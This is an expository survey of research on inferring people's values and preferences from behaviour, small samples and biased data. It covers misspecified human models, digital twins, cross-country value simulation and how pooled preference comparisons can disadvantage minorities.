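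They conclude that designers have to add normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that observation alone cannot supply. One example, from the essay *Normative assumptions*, is the assumption that people are right when they say they regret something. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, since they sometimes lie and have biased opinions about their own values, and deciding which statements to trust takes another normative assumption. Another essay, *humans have no values*, asks how we know that anchoring is a bias and not an odd reward function. Sales records could not settle that, so we rely on the assumption that nobody wants to pay more for chocolate because of their social security number.

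People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions of this kind. Language models may have learned many of these assumptions from human writing, but designers still have to decide whether to rely on those assumptions.

### How accurate a human model has to be

Every working system makes some normative assumptions, usually by using the Boltzmann model. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how much harm results when such a model is slightly wrong, and proved two results, one alarming and one reassuring.

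A heating dial that turns smoothly from 0 to 1 illustrates the alarming result. A person wants the dial near 0 but wildly overvalues an extremely narrow band of settings next to 1. They will almost never choose a setting in that band, so a human model that omits this quirk still predicts their behaviour almost perfectly. But if the only recorded setting falls in the band, the system will infer that they want the dial near 1. Hong and colleagues proved that such a person exists for any record of continuous choices and any assumed human model. However small the model's error, the squared error in the inferred reward function can exceed half its maximum.

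They consider this unlikely in practice because the quirk has to fall exactly on the recorded choices. Their reassuring result is that, under certain conditions,

average squared error in the reward function ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

The error in the human model is the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions. The conditions are demanding:

- Exactly one reward function must fit the data best, which excludes both the coffee ambiguity and the planner problem.
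- The behaviour must be strongly log-concave, with c measuring how strongly. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues found a simple three-by-three grid that breaks this rule, because moving up is best when the reward is low or high but not in between.
- Both errors are averages, the reward error over the records that might have turned up and the model error over the situations the person usually visits. An unlucky record could still mislead the system badly.

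The bound applies to the squared reward error, so halving the model's error lowers the limit on the reward error by only 29%. The limit is also looser for people who plan far ahead. For a given mistake about a person's discount rate, the bound on the model's error is a hundred times larger when the rates are near 0.99 than near 0.9.

To test the theory on human data, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true model of human play. They then started with a model of a near-perfect player and mixed in more and more of the imitation. The closer the model came to the imitation, the more accurately they could infer the pad's location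 from it, and small errors in the model never produced large errors in the inferred location.

This evidence is encouraging but narrow. The system had to infer only one number, and the researchers adjusted the model directly towards an answer they already had. Someone improving a model of how people choose careers has no known answer to adjust it towards.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They object that in most real cases more than one reward function fits the behaviour best. They also object to measuring error by the distance between two sets of reward numbers, because multiplying very small rewards by −1 barely changes the numbers but reverses every preference. They instead measure how differently two reward functions rank possible ways of behaving, on a scale from 0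 (identical rankings) to 1.

By this measure, a wrong β does no harm if the system has complete knowledge of the behaviour, although with a small sample it can still make the system overconfident. But any error about the discount rate or the effects of actions, however small, can lead to a distance of 0.5, at which the two reward functions are almost unrelated.

The coffee formula shows why. A learned reward function can contain a huge term that cancels out at the assumed discount rate, so it doesn't affect the predicted behaviour. At a slightly different rate, the term doesn't cancel completely. If it is worth 10,000 points and the rates differ by 0.001, about 10 points are left over, enough to outweigh preferences worth a point or two.

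The two papers disagree partly because Skalse and Abate's main results allow every possible reward function, while the system in Hong and colleagues' tests had only one unknown number and so could not contain hidden terms. Skalse and Abate accept that a shorter list of candidates might avoid the problem, provided that the true function is on it. That condition is easy to meet for a landing pad, but nobody knows how to write such a list for a decision about where a family should live.

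*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a milder result for people who are only slightly mistaken about their goal. If a reward function close to the true one explains their behaviour in every setting, the function learned from that behaviour works about as well in a new setting as the person would. The result doesn't cover biases that no nearby reward function can reproduce.

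Inferring values from the comparisons people make also requires an accurate model of those people. Someone choosing between two routes for a robot may reject the shorter one because they doubt that the robot can manage it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about a system's abilities significantly changed the preferences they gave.

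### Options the person never had

A human model also includes a list of what the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

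An assistant that is wrong about which options a person had can infer the opposite of their preference. Suppose a person who dislikes long hours has two job offers, one for 60 hours a week and one for 70, and takes the 60-hour job. The assistant mistakenly believes the offers were for 60, 40 and 30 hours. It starts with even odds on whether each extra ten hours is worth −1 point or +1 point to the person, and uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1. The correct list would have made it 73% sure that the person dislikes long hours, but the wrong list makes it 96% sure that they like them. A second choice of the same kind would raise this to 99.8%.

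In this example, the person chose the worst option on the assistant's list. Freedman and colleagues found that inference goes most wrong in this situation, which can arise only if the list omits some of the person's real options and includes a better one that they didn't have. In their simulations, lists with both errors led to an average regret of 2.06 points, compared with 0.23 for lists that only added a better option. The median regret was zero for both, so a few cases of very high regret, up to 24.7 points, account for much of the difference.

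One suggested precaution is to assume a long list of options. This helps only a little with the job offers. If the assistant adds the 70-hour job to its list, its confidence in the wrong conclusion falls only from 96% to 88%, because it still believes that the person turned down shorter hours.

### Biases that reveal preferences

A bias can make inference easier if the system accounts for it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated drivers merging into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about how much they cared. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake. A system given these drivers' planning horizon gained about half the information it needed to tell four possible reward functions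 apart.

When the system wrongly assumed that biased people followed the Boltzmann model, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. Assuming the right type of bias often improved its results a lot, even if it misjudged the strength of the bias. But all these people were simulated, with biases that the researchers had chosen and could describe exactly.

### Learning the biases from labelled examples

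An optimist could accept Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem but argue that inferring values from behaviour requires few extra assumptions. If people label some examples of bias, such as a price estimate skewed by anchoring, a learning system might generalise from them to the rest.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tested a version of this idea on twelve kinds of simulated people moving around grids, including short-sighted, overconfident and noisy ones. In one method, a neural network used 7,000 demonstrations with known reward functions to learn how a simulated person plans, then inferred the unknown reward functions behind another 1,000. The table compares this method with others by the share of the possible reward a system earned by acting on its inferences.

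| Method | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Learn the bias from 7,000 labelled demonstrations | 89.5% |
| Start from a rational planner and adjust it, without labels | 86.4% |
| Assume the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Learn planner and reward together from scratch | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. For a demonstrator with no bias, the network that learned from scratch predicted 72% of actions in new layouts, compared with 64% for the network that started from a rational planner. Yet the network that learned from scratch had learned almost nothing useful about what the demonstrator wanted.

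The results partly support the optimist. Assuming that people are roughly rational helped almost as much as thousands of labels. But 7,000 labels is a large sample, and each simulated person had the same bias in every task. The neural network also planned imprecisely. For the demonstrator with no bias, an exact planner earned 98% of the possible reward and the learned one 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the biases was smaller than this loss, and that systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

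Labels are also hard to obtain for decisions like a move abroad, because the labeller has to know what the person really wanted. It is also unclear whether examples of one bias would help with another. Racial bias looks much more like a preference than anchoring does, so a system that had learned to correct for anchoring in prices might still treat racial bias as a preference to satisfy.

### What 99% confidence means

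When a system reports a posterior of 99%, it means 99% if its human model is right. Let m be the probability that the model is right, and q the probability that the conclusion is true if the model is wrong. The overall probability is then

0.99 × m + q × (1 − m)

If m is 80% and q is 50%, this comes to 89%. Unlimited data of the same kind would raise the first figure from 99% to 100%, but the overall probability only to 90%. To reach 99%, the system would need to be at least 98% sure of its human model. A wrong model can also make q much lower than 50%, as with the job offers, where the inference was the opposite of the truth.

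Behaviour can lower m, for instance when a person does something that should be impossible under the model. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot return to a safe default in that case. But successful predictions cannot raise m above a certain point, because they equally support rival models that predict the same behaviour.

A designer can at least check how much a conclusion depends on the human model by running the same record through several models. For the five working evenings, the probability of "career first" ranged from 50% to 88%, depending on the assumed reason for working late. The designer could not tell which figure to use from five more evenings of the same kind.

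## How prior knowledge stretches a small sample

Someone who saw a colleague work late five evenings in a row would probably guess that a deadline was near, or remember that the employer checks who is online at night, rather than conclude that the colleague puts career before family. People can infer each other's wishes from a few cues because they already know so much about people. The best argument for acting on small samples is that a machine could have similar knowledge. Developers train language models on a vast amount of writing in which people describe what they wanted, did and regretted. A system built on such a model would need the record of someone's behaviour only to learn how that person differs from others.

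### Averaging one person with everyone else

A hierarchical prior is a prior for one person that comes from data about other people. In the simplest version, each person has a steady true value, these values follow a bell curve around the group's average, and each observation is the person's true value plus random noise. After n observations of a person, the best estimate is

estimate = w × (person's average) + (1 − w) × (group's average), with w = n / (n + k)

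Here k is the variance within one person's observations divided by the variance between people's true values.

Suppose the assistant wants to know how much extra pay a person would want for giving up an evening at home. Across the group, the average is £100 and people's true figures have a standard deviation of £20, for a variance of 400. One person's answers vary more than that from evening to evening, with a standard deviation of £40 and a variance of 1,600, so k is 4. If the person's own answers average £140, the estimate depends on how many there are:

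| Observations | Weight on the person's own data | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | £108 |
| 4 | 50% | £120 |
| 16 | 80% | £132 |
| 36 | 90% | £136 |

Knowing the group is worth as much as k extra observations of the person, and here k is four. With four observations of the person, the expected squared error is 400 using only those observations, 400 using only the group's average, and 200 using both.

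The value of k depends on the question. People differ in whether they eat pork, but a person's answer rarely changes from one meal to the next, so k is close to zero and one observation is nearly enough. Someone's choice of film may depend more on their mood that evening than on lasting taste, so k is large and a few observations add little information beyond the group's average.

### Learning a new user's taste from a few comparisons

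*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole reward functions. The system learns a set of shared reward functions from many users, then describes each new user as a weighted mix of them. If this reduced what it has to learn about a person from a thousand numbers to five, it would need about 125 times fewer comparisons by Zhu and colleagues' bound, provided that some mix of the shared functions fits the person.

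Tests of such methods give the system very little information about each new user. *PerSPL* (2026) uses 12 labelled comparisons per new user in one dataset, and *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses 50 in another. The second dataset has only 40 users with enough data, so the system learns all its shared knowledge from 20 of them and applies it to the other 20.

*P-GenRM* (2026) tested how well a reward model could predict which chatbot answers a user would prefer, given a few of that user's earlier comparisons. Guessing between two answers would score 50%. The model scored 59.8% with one comparison, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Adding information from groups of similar users raised the three-comparison score to at most 74.3%, and on a second dataset from 65.3% to 67.5%. Three comparisons are therefore enough for a useful guess about which answer someone will like, but the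 guess is still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

### Simulating a thousand people from interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a language model could simulate a particular person. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and repeated it two weeks later. The model was given each person's interview transcript and predicted their survey answers.

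The study's original headline, as Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) report in *Twin-2K-500*, was that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic:

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
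| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts such as age and gender | 60.4% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
| The whole interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

On the measure used for the original headline figure, the whole interview now scores 87%, while giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%. The interview closes half the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency. A fifth of the interview, equivalent to about 24 minutes, provides three-quarters of that gain, which is good evidence that a small sample can be very informative.

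Part of the gain comes from the model's general knowledge. The interviews contain explicit answers to only about one in ten survey questions, but they give a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work.

General knowledge helped little without detailed information about the person. Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions, which should have given it an excellent prior. It scored 62.2% when it had only demographic facts about a new person, barely better than always guessing the most common answer. It scored 75.2% when it had the person's interview and survey responses.

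The interviews did not help predict what people did with real money. In five economic games, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, the model given both the interview and the survey answers had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing the average choice for every person gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulated participants behaved too much like textbook profit-maximisers. An assistant deciding whether to spend someone's savings needs to predict choices like these more than answers to an opinion survey.

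### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model with enough information about one person to answer as that person would. Toubia and colleagues built twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to several hundred questions, which took each person about two and a half hours. The twins were about 72% accurate on questions withheld from them, compared with 82% for the participants' own repeated answers.

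In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared the twins with simulations that had only demographic facts, which the first test had not done. They invited the same participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely a participant was to apply for a job or share a news article. They scored each prediction by how close it was to the person's answer, so predicting 6 when the person said 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83.

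| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, the model's default answers | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The difference in accuracy between the last two rows was not statistically significant. The higher correlation means that the full twins were somewhat better at ranking people by their answers, but no closer to what each person said. Suppose two people answer 2 and 4. Predictions of 3 and 3 are each off by one point, as are predictions of 3 and 5, but only the second pair ranks the two people correctly.

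Park and colleagues' results are considerably better, and the newer model may explain some of the difference. But Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and found modest performance at best. The choice of questions probably also matters, because the interviews covered family, work and politics, as does the General Social Survey, whereas the 19 studies asked about a much wider range of unfamiliar tasks. If so, even a long record helps mainly with questions close to what it covers, and general knowledge doesn't reliably fill in the rest.

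### Who pays for the prior

The weighted average reduces error across the group but not for everyone in it. In the pay example with four observations, someone whose true figure is £140 will get an estimate of £120 on average. Their expected squared error is 500, compared with 400 if the assistant had ignored the group. For someone at the group's average, the weighted average cuts the error from 400 to 100. The prior makes the estimate worse for anyone whose true figure is more than £35 from the group's average, which is about one person in twelve.

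In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) asked four older models to fill in a personality questionnaire as each of 125 Facebook users, based on the users' posts. For openness to experience, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.58 without the posts and 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population's distribution. With the posts, its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users but 1.1 for the least open quarter, for whom the random draws did better. Most of the 125 users scored high on openness, so a model that guesses high for everyone will look accurate on average.

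In the formula, the person's own data eventually outweigh the group's. A language model has no explicit k, so it may give the person's data the wrong weight. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' answers differed from the model's default answers by 0.175 on average, and from the answers of the people they represented by 0.252. They describe the twins' answers as overly "shrunk" towards the base model. Park and colleagues found the opposite with their richest simulations, which agreed with the person on 73% of survey answers and with a generic simulation on 64%. Better models and more relevant data can therefore reduce excess weight on the prior.

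### Simulating people in 59 countries

A prior can also come from the wrong group. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, asked nine open models to answer 160 questions from the World Values Survey as people from 59 countries. They scored how closely the predicted spread of answers matched the real one, with 1 as a perfect match. The models' average scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.74, and most models did better for richer countries with more internet use. These correlations don't establish a cause, but a shortage of writing from poorer countries in the training data is a plausible one.

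More than 95% of Iraqis in the survey said they trusted their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans. GLM-4-9B, the most accurate of the nine models, predicted about 40% for both. Because it underestimated the figure for Americans too, this question alone doesn't show that the model was treating Iraqis as Americans. But on more than half of all the questions, its simulated Iraqis answered more like real Americans than real Iraqis.

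When asked to choose between freedom and security, 90% of Jordanians chose security and 70% of Americans chose freedom. When Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B to answer as Jordanians, it gave freedom a probability of 100% in English and security a probability of 79% in Arabic. If the language of the question can reverse an assistant's view of a person's values, the assistant has not learned those values from the person.

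A more dependable remedy was to give the models the same group's real answers to three related questions. Jian and colleagues found that this usually improved accuracy and made it more even across countries, nearly halving the relative spread for GLM-4-9B. The benefit was less reliable when a model first reworded the question to search for related ones, possibly because its own assumptions influenced which questions it found.

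### Choosing who gets a kidney

The prior may also leave out people's doubts. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked language models, all since superseded, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a donated kidney, and compared their choices with people's choices in earlier studies. Across 14 pairs of patients, 17% of people's answers went against the majority. For the models, which answered each question 60 times, the figure was between 0.2% and 6%.

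One person who answered 60 times might be as consistent as a model, so a model that repeats itself is not necessarily overconfident. Dickerson and colleagues provided a better test when they added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in most of the scenarios, but the models almost never did. Hosseini, who led the study, suggests that people may flip a coin because they don't want agency over the outcome, according to *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State news article (Fetzer, 2026). If so, people can use the coin to express a view about who should decide, and a system that always names a patient ignores that view.

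The models also tended to base their choices on a single attribute. People generally favoured younger patients, but could prefer an older one if the younger drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless.

Dickerson and colleagues showed language models 20 choices by one person and asked them to predict that person's next 20, for each of 132 people. The models did little or no better than without the examples, while simple statistical models fitted to the same 20 choices did much better. The examples therefore contained useful information about the individual that the language models failed to use.

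Further training on 3,960 choices pooled from all 132 people worked better, raising the accuracy of one model, Qwen-3-14B, from 58% to 77%. The models also learned to flip a coin instead of choosing, but they were poor at predicting when a particular person would do so. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

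### What a prediction from the prior can justify

A prediction from the prior assumes that this person is like the others. That is good enough for drafting a reply to an invitation, because the person will read the draft and can change it. It also works for some decisions about groups. A caterer ordering for 500 guests needs to know only how many will want the vegetarian meal, so a prior is enough if it describes these guests and not a biased sample of other people. A prior can also help an assistant choose what to ask, since the most useful questions are those people answer most differently.

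For a decision that matters to one person, a designer can run the system with and without that person's record, as Peng and colleagues did with their digital twins. If the prediction and its confidence hardly change, they come almost entirely from the prior, and the system should not present the prediction as something it has learned about the person. This matters most when the person cannot correct the prediction, for example when it concerns the wishes of an unconscious patient.

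An assistant needs evidence from the owner that they want to sell the family house before selling it. If 95% of people in similar circumstances would want to sell, an assistant that acted on this for 1,000 such owners would sell about 50 houses against their owners' wishes. Data about more homeowners would make the 95% figure more precise, but would not show which owners wanted to stay.

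## When the people observed differ from the people affected

In the house example, 95% was the true share of people in similar circumstances who would want to sell. A real assistant would have to estimate that share from the homeowners who happened to answer a survey or leave a record, and people who want to sell are probably more likely to answer questions about selling. Its estimate would then be too high. Surveying ten times as many homeowners in the same way would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't correct the overestimate.

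### What a biased sample is worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the answers across the population, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between being in the sample and giving a particular answer. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero, and closer still in larger populations. When people decide for themselves whether to respond, ρ need not be close to zero.

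The effective sample size is the size of the random sample that would be as accurate as the biased sample at hand. Meng's formula gives it as approximately

effective sample size ≈ (f / (1 − f)) / ρ²

With f = 1% and ρ = 0.005, this comes to about 400, however many millions of people answered. Meng chose these numbers to match the 2016 US presidential election. His rough guess was that the late polls together reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. A large election survey suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for saying one would vote for Donald Trump. Someone who treated the 2.3 million as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, when the true margin was about 5 points.

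Suppose a race is tied, and 0.95% of one candidate's supporters answer a poll and 1.05% of the other's. The correlation between which candidate people support and whether they answer is only 0.005, but the sample shows 47.5% for the first candidate. For any evenly split question, the effective sample size is 4/d², where d is the gap between the two response rates divided by their average. Here d is 10%, so the effective sample size is 400. If one side is one and a half times as likely to answer as the other, d is 40% and the effective sample size is 25.

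Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A small sample with the same bias is just as far off on average, but its wide margin of error offers some protection against overconfidence.

A very large sample can still be more informative than a small survey if it covers most of the population. At the same ρ of 0.005, a dataset that covers 80% of people has an effective sample size of 160,000, whereas a 1% survey with a 60% response rate has one of about 240. Value-learning systems that serve the public rarely come close to 80% coverage. They also cannot calculate ρ from their own data, which include only people who responded, so they need an outside figure to check against.

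### Three surveys of the same vaccination campaign

US health authorities counted the COVID-19 vaccine doses given, which gave researchers an official figure to compare with survey estimates. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared this count with three surveys that asked adults whether they had had a first dose.

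| Survey | Responses | How it found people | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Households with a known email address or mobile number | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | Panel recruited by post, with tablets for people who were offline | 4 points |

In April 2021, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. The smallest survey's margins of error contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds, while the Facebook survey's margins were too narrow to see on a chart and far from the official figure.

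The Facebook survey's organisers had warned that it was meant for comparing places, times and groups, not for estimating totals. Its comparisons were only partly reliable, though this is a reasonable defence of many biased samples. The survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, and its ranking of the states had a correlation of 0.31 with the official ranking in March, improving to 0.78 by May. Nobody could have known that the ranking was more reliable in May without the official count.

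Small surveys could be inaccurate too. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates and found that 29 were significantly off, 24 of them too high. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reported an average error of 37% for an Indian survey with about 25,000 responses and 14% for one with about 2,700.

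These surveys asked about a fact that most people know and someone else had recorded. There is no official record of what people value, so a reward model with the same bias might never be corrected.

### Who supplies preference data

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares three open datasets of people's choices between chatbot answers: Anthropic's HH (2022), PRISM (2024) and the paper's own Community Alignment.

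| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators in subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473 (US, UK) | 2,215 (five countries) |

HH contains almost 1,500 comparisons per annotator, which is plenty for learning what those 115 people like. For learning what chatbot users in general like, however, it is a sample of at most 115 people, and they were not chosen at random.

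Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as asking for travel tips or help with writing, and picked the best of four answers to each. Three of the answers expressed different values, ranging in some sets from traditional and religious to secular, and in others from economic and physical security to personal autonomy. The researchers then had 21 leading language models of the time answer the same requests and scored those answers on the same scales.

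People's preferences varied widely within every country. The models' answers in English were almost all secular and in favour of personal autonomy, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. Another language model did the scoring and agreed with the human labels 80–91% of the time, so it made too few mistakes to explain this gap. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional answers.

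This uniformity limits what annotators can reveal, however well researchers choose them. Someone grieving might prefer an answer that draws on their faith, but if all four answers are secular, the record will show only which one they disliked least. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time. The models that write the options can therefore cause the coverage problem too.

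Their remedy is to ask the model for four answers at once that "represent diverse values", instead of sampling four answers independently. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. They then simulated annotators who always favoured one kind of value, and trained models on the annotators' choices. Models trained with independently sampled answers, even from 21 different models, beat the originals by the annotators' standards barely more than half the time, while those trained with varied answers from a single model usually won 70–90% of the time. The same program was used as both annotator and judge, so the test shows that training can pick up these preferences, but not that real users would be happier.

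For Community Alignment, paid annotators chose among four answers, three of them generated with the new method. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same answers. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

### How pooled comparisons can harm a minority

Even a perfectly representative sample can mislead a system that pools everyone's comparisons. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include an annotator's income, the instructions they were following, or a passing mood that makes them contradict themselves.

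A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on unlimited pooled comparisons, with every pair equally common, provably ranks options by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off, 20% have low incomes, and three possible answers have the following values to each group. The −50 stands for a student who doesn't apply because they think they can't afford college.

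| Answer | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of the grant | 2 | −50 | −8.4 | 80% |
| Brief mention | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Full guidance | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 20% |

The reward model ranks the three answers in the reverse order of their average value, and a chatbot trained on it will leave out the grant. The shares in the table are for people who always pick the answer that is better for them. If people instead make random mistakes, as in the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the shares become 64%, 50% and 36%, but the order stays the same.

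The comparisons do not show the −50. Low-income students would make the same choices if the three answers were worth −1, 0 and 1 to them, but then the averages would be 1.4, 0.8 and 0.2, and leaving out the grant really would be best. The same data fit both cases, so no algorithm could tell them apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method can always recover the order of average values from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

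Borda count can pick a different winner from majority rule, which sometimes protects a minority. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, but Borda count picks B, which wins 70% of its comparisons while A wins 60%, because everyone prefers B to C. The larger group could make A win by falsely ranking C above B, since B would then win only 40% of its comparisons. Annotators who understand the system therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences. Developers can also change the winner unintentionally by including C, since A would win without it.

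Pooling doesn't harm the ranking when the differences between people behave like random noise with the same spread for every option. That may be roughly true of slips of attention, but not of income, which matters a lot for one answer and very little for most others.

A partial remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on HH, in which half the comparisons are judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer and counted how often the reward model scored that answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so 25% of the time. Ranking answers by the low end of the predicted range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

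In the grant example, this cautious rule would choose the brief mention, the only answer that neither group puts last. It would avoid the worst harm, but it would still treat a loss of 50 the same as a loss of 1. Applied strictly, it would also let any small group nearly veto an answer they hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger in using average values, which can give too much weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

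### Two tests of whether more data helps

If a system serves unusual people badly, an obvious response is to collect more data from them. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that this works. They used 15 algorithms on 46 datasets to predict how individual people would rate text for qualities such as politeness or hatefulness.

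The algorithms' predictions were more accurate for people who tended to agree with others. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement raised the squared error by 2.5% of its maximum. If the typical error were 30 points on a 100-point scale, one standard deviation would raise it to about 34. The predictions were not significantly more accurate for people who had supplied more ratings.

The second result doesn't show that extra data is useless, because Lowmanstone and colleagues compared different people rather than adding or removing anyone's ratings, and the people who rate most may differ in other ways. It also seems at odds with the experiments in which a third comparison or a longer interview clearly improved predictions about the same person. Some of the annotators who disagree most may be careless, in which case nothing could predict their ratings well. Still, if more ratings easily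 fixed the problem, some benefit should probably have shown up across 46 datasets.

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) studied four small open language models that rated how offensive or hateful online comments were. They built a profile of each model from the cases in which it chose a rating that no human had chosen. They then compared this profile with those of the annotators in one large pool and picked out the quarter of annotators whose profiles were closest. If demographic group made no difference, about 25% of each group would fall in that quarter. The largest group, 169 men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, had the lowest share of the ten groups, at about 22%, compared with about 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

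Lai and colleagues conclude that recruiting more annotators from a group is not enough to align models with that group, and suspect that the cause is the text on which developers first train the models. Their evidence does not fully support this, because the models had not learned from this pool's ratings, so a group's size in the pool could not have affected how well the models matched it. The gap also appeared consistently only when the researchers profiled the models on three other datasets. On the pool's own comments the pattern varied, and 27% of the same group fell in the quarter closest to one model. The study does establish that a large group of annotators can still be a poor match for a model that someone else has trained, and anyone who builds a value-learning system on an existing language model is relying on such a model.

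### Recruiting, reweighting and separate models

Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users have low incomes, but they make up only 20 people in a sample of 1,000. Reweighting would restore their share by counting each of them about 12 times as much as each of the other respondents. It would also make the result noisier, leaving the 1,000 answers about as precise as 377 equally weighted ones. Everything the system learns about low-income users would still depend on those 20 people, who may be unlike the low-income users who did not respond.

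Reweighting left large errors in the vaccine surveys. The Census survey adjusted for race and education, but its estimate of vaccine uptake was still more than ten percentage points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of the small Axios–Ipsos survey by age and gender alone, to roughly imitate the Facebook survey's method. The resulting estimate was two points too high, compared with eleven for the Facebook survey in the same period. Axios–Ipsos's careful recruitment had evidently done more to reduce the error than its weighting had.

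Targeted recruitment is therefore the better remedy where possible. Recruiting 200 low-income users instead of 20 reduces the standard error on the share who hold a given view from about 11 percentage points to 3.5. Researchers can then weight the group back down to its true share when they need a figure for everyone.

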